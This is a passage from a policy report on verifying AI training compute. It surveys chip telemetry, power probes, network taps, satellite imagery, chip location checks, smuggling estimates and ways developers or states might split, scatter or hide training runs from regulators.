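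The largest test of such differences used readings that Nvidia's chips already provide. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine of these readings once a second, including power, temperature, clock speed and memory use. None of the nine reveals a model's weights or data. The researchers carried out 1,404 runs on nine chip models, totaling about 117 chip-hours. Besides training and inference, the runs included scientific simulations, video processing and cryptocurrency mining.

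Their classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, was 98.2% accurate in identifying whether a chip was being used for training. It detected 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work. When the researchers left one model of chip out of the data they used to build the classifier, its accuracy on that chip was still above 99%.

In 421 of the runs, the researchers disguised training as something else. Over five rounds, they alternated between devising new disguises and improving the classifier. By the end, it detected every disguise it had examples of. It also detected at least 99.6% of new disguises that involved several chips at once, which is encouraging because large training runs need many chips. Detection rates were lower, from 43% to 87%, for the hardest new disguises, which used a single chip and which the researchers designed with full knowledge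 of an earlier classifier. A regulator using this method would have to keep its classifier secret and continue testing it against new disguises.

The results are most useful when the suspect does not control the readings. A cloud host can use the method to check a customer, because the customer cannot alter the host's readings. A developer that owns its machines could falsify the readings, so a regulator would need chips that protect the readings from tampering. Rahman and Tajdari leave the design of those chips to others.

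### Current in the power cables

A verifier can avoid false readings by using its own probe. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200, a more recent Nvidia chip, and measured the current about 10 million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models it had not been trained on. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in current during the update. Accuracy was still about 95% when the sampling rate was 256 times lower.

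The researchers also made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways, and tested each disguise on a classifier trained on only the other three. The classifier detected at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises but only 48% to 88% under the fourth. Adding a test for the update raised detection under the fourth to at least 98%. In the cases they measured, the disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, so a developer could lose much of its training speed and still be caught.

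A classifier that works well on one set of recordings may fail on another. Gargiulo and Kulp's inference recordings covered models reading prompts but not writing answers, which loads a chip differently. When Kimpson tried their two published classifiers on new recordings, one flagged all the permitted prompt-reading as training. The other made few such mistakes but completely missed one of the hidden runs.

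Kimpson's own detector, described earlier, learns only from permitted work. The study recorded 23.4 hours of current measurements from one H200 running a small language model with 168 million parameters. On the test day, 188 complete episodes of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, were hidden in the permitted inference. The detector found all of them, with a typical delay of 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted activity, but the chip was idle for all but half an hour of that time, so the false-alarm rate for a busy chip could be much higher. Even at one false alarm every 8.8 hours, 100,000 monitored chips would produce about 11,000 an hour.

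An alarm from this detector shows that the work differs from the declaration, but not that it is training. The detector was also in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work. It therefore suits a rule that developers must declare everything, provided that inspectors have first recorded every kind of permitted work. When the reference recordings left out idle time, the detector was in alarm nearly all the time the chip was idle, so the verifier would have noticed the mistake at once.

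Other faults in the recordings are harder to notice. In one test, the two parts of the reference covered different kinds of permitted work. The detector then missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on permitted inference or idle time. The verifier could discover this fault by running some known training, because the working detector flagged all of it and the faulty one flagged only 0.17%. But this check can miss some faults. After Kimpson mixed a little training into one part of the reference, the detector still flagged ordinary training but completely missed one form of hidden training.

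Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors supervise the recordings and use checks that closely resemble the hidden work they are worried about. They should also record over several days, because a short reference recording from a single day wrongly flagged 29% of the same permitted inference on other days.

Developers may object that such probes could reveal too much. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks in which researchers used physical emissions to recover a model's design and weights, or the text of users' requests. A meter that samples more slowly would probably reveal less.

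### The rhythm of training in a building's power

A power meter on a rack or a whole building would be easier to install and guard than a probe on every chip, but it would measure many chips and jobs at once. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied whether training would still be recognizable in the combined reading. They had no suitable measurements from a real facility, so they simulated one. In most of the simulations, either one large training run or an inference service made up 90% of the load, and several small training jobs made up the rest.

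The detector looks for power that rises and falls regularly, between 0.3 and 1.7 times a second, and tracks changes in that rate. The technique comes from passive sonar and searches for gravitational waves. When the simulated operator did not try to hide anything, the detector found at least 96% of the large training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1% of the periods without such a run. An ordinary meter is enough, since it only has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

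Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Most had little effect, but the strongest concealed training in up to 73% of the five-minute periods. When the detector combined the periods from a whole day, it still caught 87% of the runs hidden this way, and it raised only three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run.

In tests with a very small language model, training with that hiding method took 93% more computing to reach the same result. If the same were true of large models, a run that normally cost $14 million in computing time would cost about $27 million. This might deter a company that wants to save money, but a government with a strong reason to train in secret could easily afford it.

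The study's main weakness is its simulation. The researchers based the simulated training load on published measurements, but they had to design the inference load themselves and have not compared it with a real service. A real building would also have other sources of rhythmic power use. An A100's power management produces a rhythm, and large batches of inference might too. Batteries or other energy storage could smooth out the training rhythm before it reached the meter, and an operator might install them for the sake of the power grid. The verifier would then need a meter between the storage and the chips.

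### Recording traffic at the boundary

Network taps provide evidence about the data that enters and leaves a cluster. The design in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* would work as follows:

1. All traffic between the cluster and the outside world passes through a gateway that contains the taps.
2. The gateway hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The developer keeps the traffic itself.
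3. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random.
4. The developer enters the matching traffic into a sealed facility, along with a description of the work that produced it.
5. The facility repeats the declared work and checks whether it gives the same traffic and hashes.

The hashes fix the record before the developer knows which parts it will have to explain. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of including at least one false record. The paper estimates that, even under very wasteful assumptions, storing a year's outgoing traffic from a cluster of 100,000 chips would take about €22.5 million worth of hard drives, less than 1% of the cost of the data center.

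Neither side would have to trust the other's electronics. A simple glass component would split the light in the cable that carries the hashes, giving the developer a copy so it could confirm that the gateway was sending the verifier only hashes. The gateway would also overwrite parts of the traffic that could carry hidden messages, using random numbers that both sides had helped to generate.

However, a tap at the boundary is meant to stop the results of hidden work from getting out, and it does not show what happened inside. It could restrict even internal models that public logs don't cover, because staff outside the cluster could use them only by sending traffic through the gateway. But a hidden model might do useful research inside the cluster and send out only a short answer. According to the paper, the gateway therefore needs support from other checks on how the developer uses its chips.

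A larger leak comes from ordinary AI outputs. Repeating an inference job does not always produce the same text, so the sealed facility has to tolerate small differences, and those differences could carry information. For a cluster of 200,000 chips at full capacity, the paper's worst-case estimate is about 40 megabits a second, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Engineers can already make inference exactly repeatable under fixed conditions, and doing so everywhere would remove most of this leak.

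Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a design for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, combines similar taps with an auditing facility inside the data center. There, at least three separate sets of machines would repeat each piece of work. One would belong to the developer's side, one to the verifier's and one to a third party, and no result would leave until they agreed. Cankaya doubts that the total number of operations, or the split between training and inference, would be enough evidence for a treaty. For instance, a rule might allow only approved models, and neither figure shows which model was running.

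The monitored boundary could enclose just a few hundred chips for inference. Training needs either a boundary around the whole training cluster or taps on the links between its chips. These taps would record training directly, but the links carry far more data than crosses the boundary. The engineering company Amodo Design is investigating whether optical splitters would work at such high data rates.

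Cankaya's design also includes an optional check of a machine's memory. The verifier fills all the memory with random data and then requests randomly chosen parts of it. If the machine returns them quickly enough, it has no room left for a hidden model. Overwriting the chips' memory would take tens of minutes, and overwriting the disks would take hours. The check would not show what the machine had done earlier, but it could force a developer to move or abandon an unlogged continuation of a training run.

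### What exists today

Researchers have tested most of the methods on only one or a few chips at a time, and two of them have not had even that kind of test:

| Method | Tested so far | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on hidden computing from power | A100s measured one at a time | An outside meter and a formula for many chips |
| Chip readings | Nine models of chip, with up to eight chips working together | Readings that the owner cannot falsify |
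| Current in the power cables | Single H200s | Many chips and a realistic mix of commercial work |
| Rhythm in a building's power | Simulations | Measurements from a real facility |
| Traffic hashing | Separate parts and a slow software simulation | A complete gateway and auditing facility |

Many of the parts for the last method can be bought or have close equivalents. Germany's stock exchange operator uses 60 devices to copy and time-stamp its network traffic, and university researchers have built a switch that removes hidden messages at high speed. The fingerprinting paper estimates that a few engineers could build a demonstration gateway within months. Specialists would then need to test it by trying to defeat it, since stock exchanges don't have to worry about rival states tampering with the equipment.

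### Combining the measurements

The limit on quantity is weak because it uses only the total energy over a period, and very different amounts of computing can have the same total. The detectors get strong results on type because they use the pattern of power over time, which is harder for an operator to change without slowing down its training. Kimpson and colleagues expect that a verifier could also use the pattern to narrow the limit on quantity, but they have not yet worked out by how much.

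The usefulness of outside measurements depends on what the data center declares. If a site declares only inference, any sign of training is evidence against the declaration, and the verifier doesn't need to know the number of operations. The same is true of a single job. If a power probe showed a training pattern on the 1,024 chips assigned to eval-sweep-3, the verifier would have good reason to doubt that the job was an evaluation.

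At a site that openly trains models, the verifier expects signs of training, so detecting them doesn't reveal whether a hidden run took place alongside a declared one. The verifier needs to know whether the site did more training than the developer declared, and total power is only weak evidence of that. The verifier would have to rely on re-execution and on matching each chip to a declared job. A rule could reduce this problem by requiring developers to keep training and inference in separate buildings, or at least behind separate meters.

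Some of the work of developing a new model would not look like training. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at a task, and generating those attempts is inference. The studies mostly tested training on existing data. A detector might recognize the updates to the model during reinforcement learning but reveal little about how much computing went into the attempts.

### What a trial would have to show

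A trial in a working data center would first have to show that an outside meter can detect the rhythm of training. Tests on a single chip cannot settle this. On one busy A100, the rhythm changed power draw by only about 0.4%, but Kimpson and colleagues expect a much larger change when many chips stop together to exchange results. They plan to measure this on several chips with an outside meter, but they do not yet have the equipment. A full trial would compare the meter's readings with those from the chips themselves, including while batteries and cooling equipment were running.

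The hidden runs in the trial should also be small compared with the data center. At 40% utilization, a run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 3.3% of the chip-hours that 100,000 H100s have in 90 days. In the simulations, the large training run always made up at least 20% of the load. A smaller run might be undetectable at the building's main meter, in which case the trial would have to test whether meters on individual rows or racks could detect it. If the verifier put probes on only some of the chips, it would also need to stop the operator from moving hidden work to the others.

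A trial would have to cover months of ordinary work, with many models, changing demand and regular loads that resemble training. If a meter had a 1% chance of a false alarm every five minutes, it would produce about three false alarms a day. The trial should record how many alarms inspectors had to investigate and how often they could find the cause without seeing the developer's secrets.

Finally, a separate team should try to hide training runs, with full knowledge of the sensors and time to adapt. It should measure the overhead of hiding on a large model, because the 93% estimate comes from a model with only 30 million parameters. The trial should include declared training as well as inference, so that the verifier has to judge whether there is too much training, not just whether there is any. The inspectors who judge the alarms should not know when, or whether, the other team is training.

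## Could a large cluster be kept off the books?

Outside sensors and compute accounting both cover only clusters the verifier knows about. Whether an owner could keep an off-book cluster secret depends mostly on its size, since a larger cluster needs more power, cooling and chips.

### Power and size

A server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which came after the H100, draws up to about 14 kilowatts. That is 1.8 kilowatts per chip, or roughly 2 with cooling. An average American home uses about 1.2 kilowatts. The B200 also does more work. The chip counts in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of smuggling by a research organization that tracks the AI industry, imply that one B200 is worth about 2.5 H100s. At 40% utilization, clusters of three sizes compare as follows:

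| B200s | Power with cooling | Homes using the same power | Similar load | Time to perform 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 megawatts | 1,700 | A large hospital | 4 months |
| 10,000 | 20 megawatts | 17,000 | A paper mill | 12 days |
| 100,000 | 200 megawatts | 170,000 | A small aluminum smelter | 28 hours |

The largest of these would be a major customer for any utility. The smallest would not stand out in most cities, but it could reach the EU's threshold in four months.

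### Satellite images

Seen from above, cooling equipment distinguishes a data center from other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters. It would need rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are rare on buildings that small. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A site with a tenth of that computing power could use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets, and a cluster with a hundredth of it would fit in a 12-meter container.

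In 2025, Joshua Clymer built a program to detect data centers in satellite images. In a test, it recognized every data center above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10-megawatt detection limit rests on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The limit also depends on the owner not trying to hide the site.

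Infrared images might help find data centers that their owners conceal. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, consider them particularly promising for this because the heat from the chips is difficult to mask. They cite precedents from nuclear monitoring, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses satellite images to check what states have told it and to plan inspections.

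The most detailed public map of AI data centers comes from Epoch AI. According to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the first version covered 13 large American sites with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, about 15% of the roughly 15 million that manufacturers had delivered worldwide. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers find sites through news stories, satellite images and their own earlier work, then use images, permits and company documents to estimate each site's power and computing capacity.

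Epoch set out to map only very large sites, so the 15% is not a detection rate. However, its researchers also told TechSpot that some facilities are so obscure that no news story, rumor or database mentions them. Their capacity estimates are also rough, because they work out a site's power from the number and size of its cooling fans, and the result can vary by a factor of two depending on fan speed. A developer that declared 50,000 chips at a site and installed 100,000 might therefore escape notice. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that Epoch's published method does not explain how to analyze the images, which makes the work harder for others to repeat.

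Even a clear image of a data center does not show who is using it. An undeclared cluster could occupy a well-known building under another company's name.

### Electricity, permits and equipment

A utility would know about a 10-megawatt customer, but it might not know that the customer was training AI. Data centers draw nearly the same power day and night, which distinguishes them from most commercial buildings but not from smelters, paper mills, chip factories or cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. That averages 75 megawatts per mine, enough to power about 37,000 B200s.

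The number of candidates also rises quickly as the sites get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, which is probably too low. For sites above 1 megawatt, they can only place the number between 1,325 and 30,000, before counting hospitals and cold stores. Power records are most useful when combined with images, because a building that looks like a warehouse may have a surprisingly large electricity connection. But a site that generates its own power would not appear in the utility's records.

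As a precedent for monitoring energy, Wasil and colleagues cite economists who compared China's reported growth with its energy use and suggested that the growth figures were too high. That comparison tests whether a national total is plausible, and finding one undeclared building is much harder.

Building permits can reveal a site's planned power and cooling, and Epoch uses them to confirm what it sees in images. Permits help only where the authorities issue honest ones and let the verifier see them. Equipment orders are another possible source. Hospitals buy the same chillers that a 1-megawatt cluster would use, so sales of cooling equipment would reveal little about small sites. An order for thousands of high-speed network switches would be more suspicious, since few other buildings need them. However, Koopmanschap and Barten looked at eight proposed agreements, and none of the policy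 types they found covers sales of cooling or networking equipment.

### Intelligence and inspections

Intercepting communications is of limited use because the heavy traffic of a training run passes between chips inside the cluster, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect the traffic that leaves the site to be modest and irregular. Sensors for vibration, sound or electromagnetic emissions can detect machinery that satellites cannot see, even underground. But someone has to place them near the site, so they are better for checking a suspected site than for searching a whole country.

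Inspectors also need a reason to suspect a site. The IAEA failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program in the late 1980s and early 1990s, which Avellar and Grunewald attribute partly to the agency's reliance on routine inspections of particular facilities. The agency has since moved toward assessing everything it knows about a country's nuclear capabilities. An equivalent approach for AI would combine inspections with data on chip sales, satellite images and reports from insiders, and would give inspectors the right to visit undeclared sites.

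Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections as highly effective at showing whether chips are where they should be. Inspectors would compare a random sample of serial numbers with an inventory and check that the machines work. Even without an inventory, an inspector may notice that a building is far too small for the number of chips its owner bought. To save travel costs, the authorities could instead pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby embassy or consulate.

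### Checking a chip's location

A third option is to use the chip itself. In ping-based location verification, a server at a known place sends a message to a chip. The chip signs its reply with a secret key that is unique to it, so the verifier knows which chip replied. The time this takes limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time / 2

Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a chip's reply reaches a server in Singapore within 6 milliseconds of the server's request, the chip is at most 600 kilometers away, or 900 kilometers if the signals traveled at the full speed of light. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so the chip is not there.

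A late reply proves much less than a quick one, because the chip might be far away or the network slow. An owner could delay replies on purpose, but the range of possible locations would then be suspiciously wide, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out. Avellar and Grunewald warn of more serious attacks, including taking control of the servers that measure the delay.

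*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 assessment by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, concludes that the best way to track chips is a central ping-based system, with physical inspections to follow up leads. The system could operate at a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and would make smuggling more expensive. CSET also finds significant shortcomings that it thinks have received too little attention.

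In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, about how they reached this view. The researchers asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only pings and physical inspections met all four criteria. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. Avellar and Grunewald rate mail-in inspections, in which owners send chips in, as highly effective, while CSET considers them insufficiently secure.

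Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a ping-based system would cost less than $1 million for developing the chips' built-in software, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for servers. The yearly figure matches the estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Neither figure covers the investigators needed to follow up leads. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) argues that connecting the most secure part of a chip to an outside network would give hackers a new way in, and notes that some export-controlled chips lack the necessary component.

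This technology suits export controls better than a search for off-book clusters. It can show that a chip is in Malaysia rather than China, but its error of several hundred kilometers is far too large to tell a declared building from an undeclared one nearby. It also works only when the chip is installed and connected, and nobody would notice if an unregistered chip failed to respond.

The Chip Security Act would not close this gap. A House committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026, and Congress was negotiating it as part of the annual defense bill in November. The bill text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) covers chips that are exported or change hands abroad, so a cluster built with chips sold inside the United States would fall outside it. The bill also lets the government choose "periodic" inspections instead of pings. Rehman, who has no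 legal training, objects that the bill does not require these inspections to be random or at short notice, so an owner could prepare for them.

### Chips that have already gone missing

Smuggling is evidence of how many chips can escape the authorities' notice. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's.

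The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Indictments and news investigations point to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch assumed that these covered between 10% and 80% of all smuggled chips, with a middle value of 25% based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. It combined the resulting estimate with one from the Chinese side, based on the number of sellers and how much each sold.

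Two other estimates are broadly similar. The Center for a New American Security put the number smuggled in 2024 at 140,000 chips, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Their agreement is weak confirmation, because Epoch and ChinaTalk both drew on the Center's work.

Customs data is a more independent check. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Searching for individual shipments finds far less. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth about $13.4 million in total.

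In the Supermicro case, the largest prosecution, prosecutors allege that the defendants sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company that passed most of them on to China. Epoch estimates that the servers contained about 80,000 chips, equivalent to 141,000 H100s. Prosecutors do not allege that all the chips went to one site, but a site with all of them could have performed 10^25 FLOP in about two days. According to the indictment, the buyer had nowhere to store or use so many servers. When inspectors came, the men allegedly showed them non-working replicas, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a law firm. BIS had put a hold on shipments to the buyer long before the charges became public.

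Bloomberg reported another large discrepancy: Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia had found only about 86,000 at its sites. If 50,000 were really missing and inspectors had asked to see ten chips picked at random from the import records, the chance of finding all ten would have been about 1%. Epoch allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips reached China. For a much smaller case, involving a company called Hao Global, Epoch could rely on a plea deal covering 1,776 H100s.

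Authorities can find such schemes through trade and license data, intelligence, tips from industry, voluntary disclosures and checks on buyers abroad, according to Feldgoise. US agencies have also hidden tracking devices in some server shipments, according to a Reuters report relayed by SiliconANGLE (2025).

These cases show that tens of thousands of chips can go missing, sometimes for a year or more. But smugglers sell to many buyers, so the cases don't show that anyone has run a secret cluster of that size. Epoch has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could identify many of the other owners and leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, but that limit is a hundred times the size at which satellites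 can reliably detect a cluster.

### A company hiding from its own regulator

A company could most plausibly hide a cluster of a few thousand chips. About 4,000 B200s could perform 10^25 FLOP in a month. They would draw 8 megawatts, which is below the range where satellite detection has worked. Location checks could not distinguish between buildings in the same region, and no regulator in the EU or the United States routinely sees the sales records that would reveal the purchase.

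But the chip supplier, the builders, the utility, the bank and the company's own staff would all know something about the cluster, and the same government could compel them all to answer investigators' questions. A cluster of 100,000 B200s would cost billions of dollars and need as much power as a city. A well-known developer would find it extremely hard to explain that much spending, so the secret would probably not last long enough to be worth the risk.

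### A company renting abroad

A developer that rents chips in another country doesn't have to hide anything physical. The data center may appear on public maps, and each chip is where its owner says it is, so neither satellites nor pings would reveal anything wrong. A bill of about $14 million, enough for a run of 10^25 FLOP, might not seem unusual to a large cloud company. The developer could also rent through an affiliate with a different name. Ownership is hard to trace even for domestic customers. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) reports that at least two of Nvidia's customers in California have Chinese owners.

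Such arrangements are also often legal under US export rules, so Epoch left foreign cloud computing out of its smuggling estimate. A developer's home regulator may therefore have no foreign authority looking for the same thing.

This plan has a weakness, because the cloud company has its own records of the work. If the company's country were part of the same agreement, the verifier could ask for a list of all large customers and find out who was behind each one. A developer would then have to rent from a country outside the agreement, and the members could refuse to sell chips to that country.

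### A state hiding its own facility

A state has the best chance of hiding a large cluster because it controls many of the sources a verifier would use. It can withhold permits and power records, close its airspace and punish anyone who talks. It may also make its own chips or stockpile smuggled ones. If 5% of Epoch's 660,000 H100-equivalents ended up in one place, they could perform 10^25 FLOP in about nine days. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state is actively hiding it.

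A rival state does not need permission to use satellites, intercept communications or recruit informants. These methods have exposed well-protected sites before. In 2009, the United States, Britain and France revealed that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain, before the plant had started operating. Koopmanschap and Barten think 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal.

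A hidden stock would also be hard to replenish. TSMC makes nearly all advanced AI chips, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. If an agreement tracked every new chip from these factories, a state could hide only what it already had, and the search would be needed only once, at the start. China's efforts to build its own supply chain make this less certain. The stock hidden at the start could still do serious harm. A secret site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about three days.

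## Can a run be too small or too scattered to be noticed?

An off-book cluster gets harder to find as it gets smaller, and most of the other checks also work best against a large run in one place. A developer might split a run among several accounts or spread it over many sites. As training methods improve, the developer may also need far less compute to get the same result. And some of the work that goes into a model may not count toward a legal threshold.

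### Splitting a run among accounts

A developer could try to hide a large training run by dividing it into jobs that each fall below a reporting threshold, using different accounts or cloud companies. Some bank customers do something similar, known as structuring, when they divide a large sum of cash into smaller deposits because banks have to report large cash transactions. The developer must still declare the model if its total compute exceeds the EU or California threshold, but each cloud company may see only part of that total.

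Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that cloud companies could put the pieces back together. They make five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud companies can host the training of a leading model.
- These companies can record each job's hardware, duration, network traffic and energy use without seeing the customer's code or data.
- They know who their customers are.
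- They share information about large jobs with each other or with a regulator, perhaps using code numbers instead of names.
- Developers want to finish training within about 18 months. If structuring safely would take three years or more, Seferis and Fist consider the problem solved, because the rest of the field would have moved on.

Cloud companies already collect most of the data, but they share little of it. Seferis and Fist see this as mainly a political problem, since countries would have to agree on a common procedure.

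Seferis and Fist's method has two stages. The first sorts jobs by total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the connections between machines. It classifies a job as training if the job exceeds the limits on all three measures, and as possible training if it exceeds one or two. The limit on total operations has to be far below the legal threshold, because small jobs can add up to a large run. For a threshold of 10^26 operations, they suggest a limit of 10^24.

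The second stage looks at all of a customer's possible training jobs over every time period. It adds up jobs that ran one after another, and jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. If a combined total is too large or the work too fast, inspectors look more closely. Seferis and Fist say that disguising the jobs would not help much, because adding activity does not reduce the computation that training requires.

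They support all this by argument alone, without testing the method on real or simulated cloud records. They point out that public datasets of cloud jobs do not represent the training of leading models. "Likely feasible" is therefore a judgment about a design, and nobody has measured how often the method would catch a split run.

No one has measured how many honest customers a speed limit would flag. Seferis and Fist would set the limit low enough that training a leading model without exceeding it would take at least three or four years. For a run of 10^26 operations over three years, the limit would be the peak speed of about 1,070 H100s, and any customer using more than that would face an inspection. They consider the false alarms acceptable because few companies can pay for a leading model. However, many more companies can rent 1,000 chips. With a threshold of 10^25 operations, the limit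 would fall to about 107 chips.

The method also adds up jobs separately for each customer, so it can miss a developer that rents through an affiliate nobody has connected to it. The method does not cover a developer's own data centers. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that it could also fail if the pieces of a run could train almost independently and hardly needed to exchange data.

### Scattering a run over many sites

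Scattering a training run across many sites has become more realistic. In ordinary training, groups of chips exchange updates after every step, so slow connections can prevent a large run. Newer methods let each site train on its own for a while before the sites combine their results, and they compress the data sent. Seferis and Fist cite experiments that reduced communication about 500-fold, but only for models with up to a billion parameters. A later project trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet.

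Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, finds that scattering a run raises its cost, steeply at the largest scales, but that runs above current thresholds remain possible. This result comes from a simulator and extrapolates far beyond published distributed runs. The largest of these, which trained a 72-billion-parameter model, took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twentieth of the EU's threshold. Rahman also assumes that the developer has enough good training data, which may not be true for the largest runs.

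Seferis and Fist argue that even if a scattered run cut its traffic a thousandfold, it would still exchange data in a large, regular pattern that a cloud company could recognize. Rahman thinks that monitoring internet traffic would achieve very little, because most traffic is encrypted and the amount need not be unusual. The first view is plausible for a cloud company, which knows which of its customers' large jobs are exchanging data, and the second for an internet provider, which would have to pick out a few sites among millions of households and businesses. For rented chips, a verifier could ignore traffic and add up everything a customer ran at the same time, but this would flag more honest customers.

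Rahman rates six countermeasures by how well they would work and how much they would burden everyone else:

| Countermeasure | Against companies and other non-state groups | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low |
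| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

Rahman recommends all of these measures except speed caps and traffic monitoring. Several work better against a scattered run than a concentrated one. Scattered training wastes some of its computation, so it needs more chips in total, and a registry that covers most of the world's chips is more likely to reveal some of them. A scattered run also needs more people to buy, install and repair equipment. If each loyal employee has a 0.2% chance of reporting the run, increasing their number from 50 to 500 raises the chance of at least one report from about 10% to 63%.

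The memory limit is the least familiar of these ideas, because rules on registering clusters have so far defined size by computing speed alone. But a model also has to fit into the chips' memory. The draft treaty requires registration of clusters faster than 16 H100s, and Rahman proposes that it also cover any cluster with more memory than 16 H100s. Rahman estimates that this would raise the cost of an undeclared run of 10^25 FLOP by roughly half.

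Inspectors who find one site may find evidence there of the others. But runs that use newer training methods can continue after losing a site, so Rahman advises inspecting all the suspected sites at the same time. Rahman also suggests rewarding whistleblowers who report unauthorized training, through a program similar to the one in the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act. That bill, which the US Senate has passed, would reward people who report violations of chip export rules.

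### Getting the same result with less compute

A run may also escape notice because it is efficient. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

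According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic clarified that its figure includes training after the main run. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for the company's largest models to have used more. Nesov had estimated about 3 × 10^26 for one family of Claude models, but now thinks the true figure was much lower.

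This makes it harder to spot an undeclared run from the outside. If a model seems far too capable for its declared compute, the developer may have left something out. But anyone who had applied that test to Claude in 2026, using public estimates, could have suspected an omission when the developer was just efficient. Developers usually keep their compute figures secret for competitive reasons, so outsiders have little to calibrate their estimates against.

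Efficiency also weakens a fixed threshold over time. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, C, and related it to training compute, F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the training methods. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of Llama models, since Meta had used the same methods within each family. On average, k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell each year by a factor of:

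exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

At that rate, a result that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^26 / 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP in two years. The compute needed would drop below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP after about 15 months.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Using only one of the Llama families at a time gives central estimates of 4, 5 or 20, and the full range runs from 1 (no improvement) to 50. An earlier estimate that Seferis and Fist cite was about 3. The effect on a threshold of 10^26 varies accordingly:

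| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute for the same result after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
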